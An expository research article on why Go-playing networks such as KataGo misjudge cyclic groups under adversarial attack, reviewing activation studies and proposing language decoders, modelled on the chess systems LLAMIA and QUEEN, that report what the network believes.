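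The same arithmetic matters more for eyes than for liberties. If the ring has one eye and its stones pass eye counts in this way, a stone elsewhere in the ring has a count of two after 12 rounds. In his comments on the study of Leela Zero, Wu advised researchers to look at eyes before liberties for this reason. In training games, groups with two or more eyes live almost regardless of what surrounds them, so a network that overcounts eyes should predict life with confidence. A large number of liberties is less decisive, because a group with no eyes can have many liberties and still die if everything around it is permanently alive. Eyes also make a better test for a decoder, because KataGo's inputs include exact liberty counts up to three but no count of eyes, so a decoded "four eyes" could not have been copied from the input.

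These figures only illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured such counts in KataGo. KataGo learns separate weights for each layer, so it could learn to weaken or stop a message after a certain distance. It also has global pooling, which does not depend on messages between neighbours. Its depth also limits the number of laps. At two points per block, a message needs about 20 blocks to go once round a ring of 40 stones, and the network the attackers beat had 40 blocks. The error is therefore possible at that depth, but it would not grow indefinitely.

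Wu did not expect small rings to cause trouble, because a few layers can recognise the stones around a one-point eye as a single shape, and such shapes are very common in the training games. He estimated that large rings that are not already safe for another reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A count that works on every branching group but fails on loops would therefore be right more than 99.9% of the time, so training would put little pressure on the network to replace it with something more complicated. Wu was over 70% confident in this general explanation, a convolutional network plus a shortage of examples, but said the details might be wrong.

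In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, Robert Jasiek asked how Wu could know that the network had any general idea of life and death, let alone which wrong idea it had, when nobody had reverse-engineered it. This is a fair objection to the details about message passing, but a weaker one to the claim that loops matter, because tests on edited positions can show that from the network's outputs alone.

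### Exact inputs, transformers and stubborn variants

If KataGo's only error were overcounting literal liberties, it should recover once a ring has three or fewer, because its input then marks every stone in the ring with the exact number. Wang and colleagues note that the liberty inputs did help with an older weakness, failing to notice that a very large group was in atari. KataGo's sudden loss of confidence just before many captures is also consistent with such a recovery, although by then its search would have found the capture anyway.

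Other games show that KataGo can go wrong even when its input contains the exact number of liberties. Where the capture came three moves after the decisive mistake, the attacker had time to place only two stones. Unless KataGo filled some of its own liberties, the ring had at most two at the time of the mistake, and the input contained that number. In the atari attack, which is a clearer case, the victim connects a bamboo joint and leaves the entire ring open to capture on the next move. When the victim's search considered the connecting move, the network received a position in which every stone of the ring was marked as having one liberty. The victim still lost most of its games with 512 visits. It had been through nine rounds of extra training, so it may not make its mistakes in the same way as the 2022 network.

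The network therefore had some information indicating that the ring would die, but that information did not decide the outcome. For the last few moves, this favours the "correct information, unused" account, or an overcount of something other than literal liberties, such as eyes. It does not refute Wu's account of the earlier stages, because a ring can be past saving while it still has eight liberties, and at that point the network has only its own estimate.

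The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained is a stronger test of the claim about convolutions. It received the same inputs as KataGo, but information in its 16 layers did not have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. It still misjudged rings, including one built by hand on an 11×11 board, which it got wrong even with 512 visits. On a board that small, lack of depth is unlikely to explain the error. The network's vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of declining as it grew stronger. The adversary trained against it also beat a small convolutional network trained for comparison, so the attack did not depend on a peculiarity of transformers.

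In 2023 Wu wrote that a transformer might or might not do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go. A transformer could learn to add up liberties step by step along a group, because that works on nearly all the positions it trains on, but its design doesn't force it to.

Tseng and colleagues suggested self-play as the more likely cause, since a program trained only against its own style of play may learn a method of judging groups that fails on rings. Ju and colleagues provide evidence that self-play is not necessary. Their two networks learned from human games, and the one built only from convolutions misjudged rings badly. Large, endangered rings almost never occur in either self-play or human games, so the shortage of examples is the part of Wu's explanation that has held up best.

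Ju and colleagues measured the misjudgment with an output much like KataGo's ownership head, on the same scale from −1 to 1. On rings from 24 of the original adversary's games, the convolutional network had a mean squared error of 2.58, and the network that mixed convolutions with transformer blocks had 1.07. The maximum error at a point is 4, for complete confidence in the wrong owner, and predicting 0, which favors neither player, gives an error of 1. If the average covers only the ring's stones, as its size suggests, the convolutional network typically predicted the wrong owner with a value of around 0.6. The mixed network did no better on average than predicting 0 everywhere. It may have judged some rings correctly and others very badly, but it had not learned a general solution.

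Training on rings has also produced uneven results, which a single faulty counter does not easily explain, since a network that learned to stop counting after one lap might be expected to handle all rings from then on. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round contest, the adversary kept finding new versions of the ring. It began with rings that contained an eye and enclosed a small living group, then enclosed a very large group, then small ones again. Later it added one to three kos, and it finished with a compact diamond of stones inside a square ring. The team concluded that what the network had learned did not carry over smoothly from one version to the next.

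Wu saw something similar in KataGo's main training run. Within two months of adding ring positions, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many cases, but some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn. In a later comment he listed some of the variables: the size of the ring, the size of its eye, whether the group inside is alive, what the ring is racing against and whether there is a ko. Each combination can require a different evaluation. Perhaps training corrects the effects of a bad count in one familiar situation after another without correcting the count. Or there may be no single count, only a collection of rules of thumb that all fail on rings. A decoder could help distinguish these possibilities if it reported the same inflated count for a ring that the repaired network evaluates correctly.

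### What the activations show

Wang and colleagues have published the only known comparison of KataGo's activations on rings. They built pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one without. They chose the pairs so that the score, the status of every group, the liberty counts and the best next moves were the same, or almost the same, in both positions.

| Pair | Change between the two positions | True status of the ring |
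|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two adjacent stones swap colours, which breaks the ring | Dead |
| From a human's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour, which breaks the ring; the score changes by at most a point | Dead |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | One stone moves by a single point, which leaves the ring open but still possible to close | Alive |
| Control, based on the previous pair | The latest stone changes place; the near-ring is already broken in both positions | Unchanged |

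In the two pairs with a dead ring, many versions of KataGo evaluated the closed and open positions very differently. None of these tests used search, so the difference comes from the network's own calculations.

The team also compared nine checkpoints, to see how training on rings had changed the network. They took the 2022 victim, four checkpoints from before it and four from after, spaced at roughly equal amounts of training. Only the last two had trained on ring positions. All nine received the same closed-ring position from the human's game. For each layer $l$ and checkpoint $m$, the researchers calculated the largest difference from the victim's activations, relative to the victim's largest activation in that layer:

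$$D_l(m)=\frac{\max_j\left|a^{(m)}_{l,j}-a^{(\mathrm{victim})}_{l,j}\right|}{\max_j\left|a^{(\mathrm{victim})}_{l,j}\right|}$$

Here $j$ runs over every point and channel. Layer 1 handles the input, and layers 2 to 41 correspond to the 40 blocks.

The checkpoints differed little up to about layer 11. The newest then began to differ from the rest, clearly by about layer 16 and much more strongly at layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged each channel over the board before comparing, the checkpoints followed a similar pattern up to layer 21, after which both ring-trained networks diverged from the rest. Ordinary training over a similar number of steps had not produced changes this large.

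Wang and colleagues inferred that the misjudgment happens in the later layers, perhaps especially around layer 21. The comparison shows only where training changed the network's response to one position, and training can correct a mistake in a later layer than the one where it arises. If early layers passed an inflated count to layer 20, the easiest fix might be to train layer 21 to give that count less weight. Measuring only the largest difference in a layer could also miss many small changes in earlier layers.

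The pairs show the ring's effect more directly, and the most striking layer was 26. In the victim's activations there, two or three channels differed across the entire board between the closed and open versions of the position from the human's game. The two clearest are labeled M4 and K15 in the published plots. The same channels differed in the hand-built pair, with the signs reversed because the other player was to move. Layer 25 showed no comparable pattern. Some early layers also had channels that differed across the whole board, but only slightly.

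The same channels also stood out when the researchers compared the victim with the newest ring-trained checkpoint on a single closed ring. Training on rings had changed them much as breaking the ring did. In the pair with a living ring, the difference was visible but fainter, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the group being alive regardless of the loop's effect. Another possible reason is that the open ring in that pair could still close. KataGo is known to misjudge rings with a stone missing, so the network may have treated both versions partly as rings. The control pair produced no unusual difference in M4 or K15, so they do not react to just any moved stone.

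These results fit a ring detector, but they also fit a channel that tracks whether the current player is ahead. In the pairs with a dead ring, breaking the loop also changes which player KataGo predicts will win. A channel tracking that prediction would differ across the whole board and change sign with the player to move. It would respond more weakly where KataGo was winning in either case, and it would ignore an irrelevant stone. It would also change in a network that had learned to recognise the ring as lost. M4 and K15 may therefore contain KataGo's evaluation of who is winning, computed somewhere downstream of the original error. A count of one group's liberties or eyes would more naturally appear on or around that group. The study reported no pairs in which the predicted winner changed for reasons unrelated to rings, which it would have needed to separate the two readings.

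Wang and colleagues cautioned that the problem might originate elsewhere and only show most strongly in the channels at layer 26. Three pairs are too few to show that the same channels react to rings of every size and shape. The researchers did not alter M4 or K15 to see whether KataGo's prediction changed, so they could not show that the network relies on them. They also selected the pairs after the adversary had exposed the flaw, and without that knowledge nobody could have singled out these two channels from the 256 in that layer.

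There appears to be no later study of KataGo's activations on rings. The closest work is by Ju and colleagues, who displayed the attention of their own mixed network, meaning how strongly it drew on each point when computing another. In one position, attention from a chosen point fell only on the white stones that survived to the end of the game, although they were scattered across the board. This suggests that the network could mark living stones over long distances. But the researchers chose which point, layer and attention pattern to display, and did not test whether that pattern affected the network's judgment of a ring.

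### What the ladder study adds

The earlier study of Leela Zero did include a causal test, but on ladders rather than cyclic groups. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker puts the fleeing stones in atari with every move, usually until they reach the edge of the board and die. A friendly stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, can save them. The researchers chose Leela Zero partly because it has to compute ladder outcomes itself, while KataGo gets them from ordinary program code.

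They made 50 pairs of boards, each with and without a breaker, and measured the probability that the network gave to the attacker's next move in the ladder. On average it was about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one. The researchers then ran the network on the board without a breaker while replacing selected activations with those from the other board, a method called activation patching. They expressed the result as a share of the full effect:

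$$\text{effect}=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

An effect of 0% means the replacement changed nothing, and 100% means it did as much as putting a real breaker on the board. Replacing channel 118 in the first five layers, a total of 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9%. The next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7%. So in at least one case, a network of this kind stores a tactical judgment mostly in a single channel that a researcher can find and change. The judgment also formed about as early as it could, given that information travels at most two points per block.

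Explaining how the network computes that channel's values proved harder. The team identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that contributed, but together they recovered only 31.5% of the full effect. The work also covered ladders running in just one of the four diagonal directions, because the network uses a separate mechanism for each. A large ring bends through every direction, and its status depends on eyes, outside groups and liberties, so the network may not have a bottleneck for it as narrow as channel 118.

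None of this work addressed rings. In the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, one of the Leela Zero researchers wrote that she had not looked into the attack, and that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress. She thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. A natural next step would be to apply the same patching method to KataGo, copying activations from an open ring into the calculation for a closed one to see which layers and channels change the verdict. Copying M4 and K15 alone would be inconclusive, because replacing the network's estimate of who is winning would also change the verdict. A count would have to appear earlier in the network and track the number of liberties or eyes even when the winner stayed the same.

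A decoder that received only the activations at a ring's own stones could miss part of what KataGo has computed about the ring. In the Leela Zero study, many channels kept their meaning from layer to layer, and most information about a point stayed at that point. But some channels were shifted down by one row, which left the top edge of the board free to hold information about whether to pass, and information about who was winning lay in checkerboard patterns across the board. The researchers confirmed the arrangement for passing by predicting which of four rotated, otherwise equivalent positions would make the network most likely to pass. The probability of passing in that position was two to three times as high as in the other three. KataGo may arrange its information differently.

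## Building a language decoder for a Go network

Nobody appears to have built a language decoder that answers questions about what KataGo has computed. Two systems from the autumn of 2026 have most of the necessary parts, though both are mainly for chess. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes LLAMIA, in which a language model uses a chess engine's activations to predict human moves, rate puzzles and comment on games. The paper also describes a version that reads KataGo. A month later, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presented QUEEN, which joins a chess network to a small language model and explains the moves it chooses.

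Anyone adapting these designs has to decide which network and which layers to read, how to pass the activations to the language model, and what to train that model to output. A poor choice at any step could produce a decoder that only repeats KataGo's evaluation of a ring, or one that describes the board without using KataGo's activations.

### Probing for words from commentary

Researchers had used human comments to study Go networks before anyone published the ring attack. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers had reviewed other players' games move by move. They picked the 30 most common Go terms in the comments and trained linear probes to predict, from a network's activations on a position, whether the comment would contain each term. They probed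 every layer of two networks, one that imitated human moves and ELF OpenGo, which later proved vulnerable to rings.

Each probe's score is how often it ranked a position whose comment contains its word higher than one whose comment doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. On ELF OpenGo, the probes scored 0.91 for "pincer" (an attack on a stone that has approached a corner), 0.86 for "ko", and 0.73 for both "atari" and "eye". Probes for patterns that a program could find on the board, such as walls and eyes, averaged 0.98. The board patterns were easiest to decode from the early layers, and the comment words from the later ones.

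Tomlin and colleagues attributed much of the gap in scores to noisy labels. Reviewers often don't mention an atari or an eye because everyone can see it, and they discuss things that never happened in the game. The "eye" probe therefore partly predicts when a reviewer will use the word. It doesn't count eyes or identify which group has them, and its training games would have contained almost no rings in danger of capture, so it could hardly have revealed the flaw in ELF OpenGo. But Tomlin and colleagues suggested combining activations with richer representations from large language models, and using similar methods to expose a program's weaknesses.

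### Which network and checkpoint

The best target is the 40-block network that Wang and colleagues attacked, which KataGo's archive lists as b40c256-s11840935168-d2898845681. It predates the training on rings, and many of its lost games are available, along with the only published activation measurements on rings. The same training run produced later checkpoints that learned from rings. A researcher could ask the decoder the same question about an early and a late checkpoint, and see whether the number of eyes it reports changes when KataGo's evaluation does.

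A good second target is the last KataGo network released before training included ring positions. It has 60 blocks and 320 channels and came out on 16 December 2022. Wang and colleagues report that the original adversary won all 50 games against this network at 200 visits. Developing the whole method on the 40-block network and then applying it unchanged to this one would show whether the method depends on quirks of a single network.

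The Go version of LLAMIA reads a network of a different design, with 384 channels and 18 blocks of a more elaborate kind. Harini and colleagues name the design but not the checkpoint, so it is unclear whether their network had trained on rings. Even if they released the trained system, it might be unsuitable for this test.

The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained is another possible target, since it also misjudges rings, and language models are transformers too. Harini and colleagues tested LLAMIA with several chess engines. When they replaced a 4-billion-parameter language model with a 14-billion-parameter one, scores improved 2.4 to 3.1 times as much with transformer engines as with convolutional ones. But the transformer engines were also larger and stronger, so this doesn't show that convolutional networks are harder to read. Also, the historical question concerns KataGo's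 convolutional networks.

Harini and colleagues retrained the connection between engine and language model from scratch for each engine, and a decoder for KataGo would probably need the same retraining whenever KataGo's design changed. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run may be similar enough to share a decoder. That would need checking on ordinary positions first, because a decoder that is inaccurate on the newer checkpoint could make it look as though KataGo's assessment of a cyclic group had changed.

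### Which layers to read

LLAMIA's Go version takes its activations from the trunk's output, just before the policy, value and ownership heads. This output contains everything the heads use, so a decoder could easily learn to report who will win or whether a group will live, but KataGo's heads already provide those predictions. To explain why KataGo predicts that a ring will live, the decoder needs the intermediate results behind the prediction, which the network doesn't have to preserve after using them. Each block adds its output to the numbers it receives, so an eye count from layer 15 might still be present in the trunk's output, but later blocks can also cancel it or obscure it with other information.

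This is a practical concern because, in the measurements on rings, the sharp differences between checkpoints began about halfway through the network. If KataGo turns a bad count into a bad verdict there, the trunk's output may contain only the verdict.

To choose a layer, Harini and colleagues trained the connection on each layer of their chess engine. They kept layer 14 of 15, from which the language model best predicted the engine's own move. They also trained linear probes on every layer.

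| Layer | Move a human played | Best move two turns ahead | Whether a tactical motif is present |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 6 | 8% | 47% | 63% |
| 10 | 13% | 82% | 70% |
| 12 | 14% | 92% | 72% |
| 14 | 14% | 89% | 71% |
| 15 (output heads) | 13% | 82% | 66% |

Choosing the layer with the best information about the engine's move is sensible for an assistant that comments on chess. But this method will favour layers near the output over a middle layer that might contain a wrong count without yet containing the decision that follows from it.

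*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined the same chess engine in more detail. It broke the engine's activations down into features, many of which respond to something a player can recognise. Features in the first layer mark simple facts, such as where the player's own pawns are. By layer 14, nearly all the influence on a move comes from features on the two squares where the move starts and ends. Two other features in that layer are active across the whole board when the engine rates the position as very good or very bad.

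The channels in KataGo's layer 26 that reacted most strongly to rings also changed across the whole board. The chess result shows that a game-playing network can use such a pattern for its overall evaluation, which makes it more plausible that KataGo's channels track who is winning instead of detecting rings. The comparison is loose because the networks play different games and have different designs. The concentration on two squares may not carry over to KataGo, since it suits the way the chess engine's policy head scores a move. KataGo has to predict the owner of every point from its trunk's output, so that output must keep more detail about the rest of the board.

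Lin and colleagues also traced one of the engine's errors to its first layer. White could checkmate at once, but the engine gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than that of a slower move. Switching off a feature that marked White's pawn on one square raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%. The researchers concluded that the engine was giving too much weight to White's need to defend. They analysed only one position, and they already knew the engine had made an error there. Still, a decoder that read only the last layers could have reported that the engine gave the slower move a higher probability without identifying the cause.

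QUEEN reads every layer of its chess network, which avoids the need to choose one. Doing the same with the 40-block KataGo would mean reading 42 sets of activations, including the input layer and the final trunk output. That would be 10,752 numbers for each point on the board, or about 3.9 million for each position. The amount per point is manageable, since one of the designs that Bhaskar and colleagues tested took in 16,384 numbers per chess square, but a Go board has 361 points and a chessboard has only 64 squares.

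Reading only layers 21 and 26 would take less compute, but nobody could have known in early 2022 that those layers mattered. A fairer way to save compute would be to choose evenly spaced layers in advance, such as every fifth one. Using a separate decoder for each chosen layer, rather than one decoder for all of them, would also help researchers locate errors. If the layer-10 decoder reported one eye for a ring and the layer-20 decoder reported four, a researcher would know roughly where to look.

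### Why the connection has to be learned

A language model's layers can directly use activations from a copy of itself because the lists of numbers have the right length and a pattern that stands for a word or idea in one copy stands for much the same thing in the other. KataGo's activations have neither property. The 40-block network has 256 numbers for each point, while the 14-billion-parameter model in LLAMIA uses 5,120 for each token (a word or part of a word), and no pattern in KataGo already corresponds to the language model's representation of a word such as "eye".

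The decoder must therefore learn the link between KataGo's activations and Go terms from training examples, and it can learn the wrong link. Suppose that in the examples, groups with many eyes also tend to have many outside liberties. The decoder could learn to output "many eyes" when KataGo's activations indicate many outside liberties, and it would still do well on ordinary positions. But it would misdescribe KataGo's error on a ring, where a group can have many of one and few of the other.

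A language model's own grasp of Go can be weak as well. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested LoGos, a model trained specifically on Go, after training it further to recognise Go terms. It received each position as text, with no activations from a Go network. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in the placement of one stone, so that a certain move gave atari in one position but not in the other. The model judged both positions correctly in 14.6% of the pairs. In 58.1%, it said the move gave atari in both. In a related test, accuracy fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more.

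This is only one model with 7 billion parameters, and the most capable models may do much better. If the language model in a decoder has the same weakness, it is unlikely to work out the status of a large ring from the stones alone, so a precise answer is more likely to come from KataGo. But the weakness could hide the effect a researcher is looking for. The two ring positions in a minimal pair differ by only a stone or two, and a language model that overlooks such changes might give the same answer for both even when KataGo evaluates them very differently.

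### LLAMIA: activations as extra words

LLAMIA translates the engine's activations into something that the language model can treat as words. A small network with three layers, which Harini and colleagues call LatentBridge, takes the list $h$ of 1,024 numbers that describes the engine's state and turns it into 32 lists of 5,120 numbers:

$$z = H(h), \qquad h \in \mathbb{R}^{1024}, \quad z \in \mathbb{R}^{32 \times 5120}$$

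Each of the 32 lists has the same length as the list that represents a token in the 14-billion-parameter version. The software replaces 32 placeholders in the prompt with these lists, and the language model processes them along with the ordinary text. Performance rose with the number of lists up to 32, but using 64 made little difference. The language model also receives a short text with the engine's best moves and their values. To consider a different move, it can play that move on an imaginary board and get new activations from the engine.

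Training has two stages, and the chess engine stays frozen in both. In the first, Harini and colleagues also froze the language model and trained only the bridge, on 5 million positions. For each position, the language model had to state the engine's top moves and evaluations from the projected activations. Training adjusted $H$ to make the correct answer $y$ to the question $q$ more probable, by reducing

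$$-\log p(y \mid H(h), q)$$

In the second stage, they trained the bridge and the language model together by reinforcement learning. The model produced eight attempts at each task, and each attempt received a reward $R$, such as a grade for its commentary. Training compared each attempt with the average $\mu$ of its group, measured in standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$A = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Attempts with a positive $A$ became more likely and the others less likely. Skipping the first stage made this training unstable early on.

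For Go, Harini and colleagues treated each of the board's 361 points as a token, with the 384 numbers from KataGo's trunk output at that point. They kept the same two stages but trained on only one task, predicting the move a human of a given rank would play. They used about 8,000 positions and tested two ranks, 5 kyu (an intermediate amateur) and 5 dan (a strong one).

| System | Match with 5-kyu moves | Match with 5-dan moves |
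|---|---:|---:|
| Language model alone | 13% | 19% |
| Language model with KataGo's top moves as text | 36% | 39% |
| LLAMIA's Go version, with KataGo's activations | 48% | 50% |
| KataGo network trained to imitate humans | 46% | 50% |

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn to use KataGo's activations. The gap of 11 or 12 points shows that the activations contain useful information beyond a list of good moves. But the task doesn't require the language model to describe a group's eyes or liberties, or KataGo's evaluation of the group's status. A language model could do well by learning which moves look natural to people, whether or not KataGo has evaluated a ring correctly.

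Adding activations also gives the language model more input and the system more trainable parts, and either change might help by itself. Harini and colleagues tested this on chess. In one control, they replaced the engine's activations with the output of ChessCLIP, a program that encodes the board but not the engine's judgments. In another, they replaced some of the 32 lists with ones from unrelated positions.

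| Chess system | Puzzle interest | Commentary | Human moves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full LLAMIA | 0.52 | 0.75 | 53% |
| Activations without the text from the engine | 0.52 | 0.73 | 53% |
| 4 of the 32 lists from other positions | 0.46 | 0.70 | 52% |
| 8 of the 32 lists from other positions | 0.38 | 0.63 | 50% |
| Text from the engine, without activations | 0.08 | 0.40 | 45% |
| Output of the board encoder | 0.08 | 0.29 | 39% |

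The puzzle column shows how closely the system's ranking matched human votes on how interesting the puzzles were, where 1 is perfect agreement. The commentary column is a grade from another language model, also out of 1. The paper's tables are sometimes inconsistent. For a harder set of human moves, they list the full system at 49% in one place and 57% in another, so small differences deserve little weight. The large differences show that LLAMIA relies on the content of the engine's activations, not just on extra capacity.

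These controls don't rule out that the language model uses the activations mainly as a description of the board and reaches its own conclusions. Another result in the paper suggests that the language model adds a good deal. A small probe on the same layer, with about 0.7 million parameters, matched only 14% of human moves and ranked puzzles by interest slightly worse than chance, while the language model did far better with the same activations. The language model's own contribution is useful for commentary, but it would make it hard to tell KataGo's judgment from the language model's when decoding.

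Harini and colleagues did not run the controls on Go, but the shuffling test would be easy to adapt to a decoder of KataGo. If the decoder describes a ring the same way when given activations from a different position, its description is not based on KataGo's activations.

### QUEEN: looking up the board at every word

QUEEN's language model has direct access to all 64 squares whenever it writes a word, with no 32-token summary in between. It uses cross-attention, in which one network computes how relevant each part of another network's activations is and takes in a weighted mixture of them. There are 16 such connections. Each links one stage of the chess network to every second layer of the language model, starting with the earliest stage and the first layer:

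$$d \leftarrow d + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CrossAttention}(d, e)$$

Here $d$ is the language model's activations, $e$ is the chess network's activations at the matching stage, and $\alpha$ is a trainable number that controls how much information passes from the chess network to the language model. Since $\alpha$ starts at zero, the language model's behavior is unchanged at first, and training gradually lets more information through.

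This design seems better suited to questions about a single group. When a decoder for KataGo is about to output the number of eyes, it could draw mainly on the points around the ring and on the layer that represents eyes most clearly. LLAMIA's chess version must fit everything into 32 lists before the language model receives the question. Its Go version keeps the points separate but uses only the last layer.

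Bhaskar and colleagues compared cross-attention with a design closer to LLAMIA's, which turned the activations of all layers into one extra token per square. With the same language model, cross-attention answered 96.1% of the hardest questions correctly and the token design 93.2%, and the two were nearly equal on easier questions. The token design's connection had 83 million trainable parameters, compared with 470 million for cross-attention, but it learned well only when the researchers also adjusted the language model. A third design, which inserted the activations into the language model's internal memory, did worse, and they dropped it.

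Bhaskar and colleagues trained QUEEN on a curriculum of questions about chess positions before training it to explain moves. A program generated all the answers from the positions. The chess network and the language model stayed frozen while the researchers trained the connections between them and a set of new tokens for squares and pieces.

| Stage | Typical question | Training steps | Accuracy on new positions |
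|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pieces on the current board | Which piece is on this square? | 50,000 | 99.97% |
| Moves on the current board | Which captures can the player make? | 60,000 | 98.97% |
| Pieces after one to eight given moves | Which pieces will be on this row? | 30,000 | 99.97% |
| Moves after one to eight given moves | Which pieces will attack this square? | 100,000 | 96.07% |

Each later stage included a small share of earlier questions so that the system would not lose its ability to answer them. These accuracies show that cross-attention can recover detailed facts about a board from a game network's activations, at least when trained on millions of labeled examples.

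Bhaskar and colleagues next trained QUEEN on explanations. A larger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the first examples, and the researchers kept about 8,600 in which the recommended move was legal and reasonably good. In each of seven further rounds, QUEEN explained a position's most promising moves by analysing the positions they led to. Another language model combined these analyses, and the chess engine Stockfish helped filter out bad ones. QUEEN then trained on the results. Its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, near the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale, although each estimate was based on only 32 games.

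QUEEN needed both the chess network and the curriculum. In tests after the first explanation training, it found an acceptable first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. The figure was 9.7% when the board was supplied as text instead of through the chess network, and 1.3% without the curriculum. A decoder for KataGo will therefore probably need a curriculum before it can explain rings.

QUEEN was much better at choosing moves than at explaining them. GPT-5.6 Sol graded how well explanations used chess concepts, giving QUEEN's 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues attributed QUEEN's weakness to invented tactical patterns, which their training could pass on from one round to the next. A decoder with this fault could correctly report that KataGo expects a ring to live but invent the four eyes it gives as the reason.

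They also asked whether QUEEN just repeats the chess network's preferred move and adds a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from the chess network 53.8% of the time. They took this as a sign that QUEEN selects moves independently. That is a strength in a player, but a decoder should report the network's choice even when another move is just as good.

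### What the systems learned to say

Neither system had to identify its engine's mistakes during training. The answers they learned from had other purposes.

| Training | Source of the answers | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| LLAMIA, first stage | The chess engine's own moves and evaluations | Repeating the engine's output |
| LLAMIA, second stage | Human moves, puzzle ratings and graded commentary | Matching people and pleasing a grader |
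| QUEEN, curriculum | A program that reads the position | Stating correct facts about the board |
| QUEEN, explanations | Language models, with filtering by Stockfish | Recommending good moves |

LLAMIA's first stage comes closest to what a KataGo decoder needs, because the right answer is whatever the engine predicts, even if the engine is wrong. But it covers only moves and evaluations, which the engine already outputs. QUEEN's curriculum includes questions about details that would help explain an error, but the answers describe the actual board, so training on them would teach a decoder to correct KataGo's misconceptions instead of reporting them.

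A Go curriculum could still follow QUEEN's order of questions. The first questions would cover where the stones are, and later ones would cover which stones form a group, how many liberties the group has and which moves would put it in atari. An ordinary program can compute all of these answers exactly. A decoder that can't locate a group in the activations is unlikely to report correctly how KataGo evaluates it.

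The questions about future positions are less suitable. QUEEN's chess network receives only the current board, so the rest of the system has to work out most of what the board will look like several moves later. This is even harder in Go, where a single move can remove dozens of stones. Training on such questions would also make the decoder better at calculating on its own, making it even less clear whether its answers come from KataGo's activations or its own calculation. LLAMIA's safer method is to play the moves, run the frozen engine on the new position and give the language model fresh activations. A researcher could then follow the moves leading to a ring's capture and ask the decoder after each one how many eyes KataGo's activations indicate.

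## Making the decoder report what the network believes

A decoder trained on true answers, as in QUEEN's curriculum, could answer every question correctly without revealing KataGo's mistake. It can work out from the stones encoded in the activations that a ring is dead, and report that, while KataGo treats the ring as alive.

Ordinary training does little to stop a decoder from reporting a group's true status instead of what KataGo believes. KataGo is right about nearly every group in normal games, so the two answers are almost always the same. If they differ on one training question in a thousand, a decoder that reports the true status gets only one answer in a thousand wrong.

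*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses a related problem about a network that predicts what a camera will show. If someone has tampered with the camera, the picture misleads people, but the network may have information about the tampering. ARC asks how to train a model to report that information. The ring reverses the situation, because people can see the truth and the network is wrong. In both cases, the decoder has to report the network's information even when another source offers an easier answer.

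### Answers that need no activations

The problem predates language decoders. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the whole sentence from the activations for one word, then make its predictions from the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language but nothing about how the network represents it. The same is true of a perfect decoder that rebuilds the Go board.

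Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that this is a practical concern. They tested a LatentQA decoder on facts such as a country's currency, using activations from a text that mentioned the country. It answered 64% correctly on average. The same language model also scored 64% when given the text and no activations. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructions were about as accurate. A decoder could therefore score well on these questions without reporting anything worked out by the model that produced the activations.

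Their next experiment resembles the cyclic-group case more closely. They trained a model on biographies of invented people, so it learned facts that the decoder had not. When the facts suited the names, the decoder gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. It was better at guessing the original, plausible facts than at reporting the shuffled ones the model had learned.

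They also reversed the roles, so that the decoder had learned about the invented people and the model under study had not. The decoder still reported the facts, with 12% to 45% accuracy depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain the lowest score but not the highest. A Go decoder that recognises a dead ring when KataGo doesn't is in the same situation.

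These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues later had some success recovering facts that existed only in a fine-tuned model's weights. But they also trained their decoder on the question "Is this statement true?", and the correct answer depended on whether the statement was true, regardless of what the model under study had computed.

### A score that truth alone cannot raise

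In an invented example, the decoder is asked whether KataGo treats a particular group as alive in each of 1,000 positions. KataGo's belief about the group is correct in 950 of them and wrong in the other 50.

| | KataGo believes alive | KataGo believes dead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truly alive | 600 | 5 |
| Truly dead | 45 | 350 |

A decoder that always reports the true status matches KataGo's belief in 95% of positions, but in none of the 50 where KataGo is wrong, the only ones that matter for finding its mistakes.

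Scoring only those 50 positions doesn't solve the problem. In 45 of them KataGo believes that a dead group is alive, so a decoder that answers "alive" to everything would score 90%. A better rule is to calculate the accuracy in each of the four cells and average the results, so that the large cells can't swamp the small ones. Let $a_{TB}$ be the share of "alive" answers when the true status is $T$ and KataGo's belief is $B$, with $A$ for alive and $D$ for dead:

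$$S=\frac{a_{AA}+(1-a_{AD})+a_{DA}+(1-a_{DD})}{4}$$

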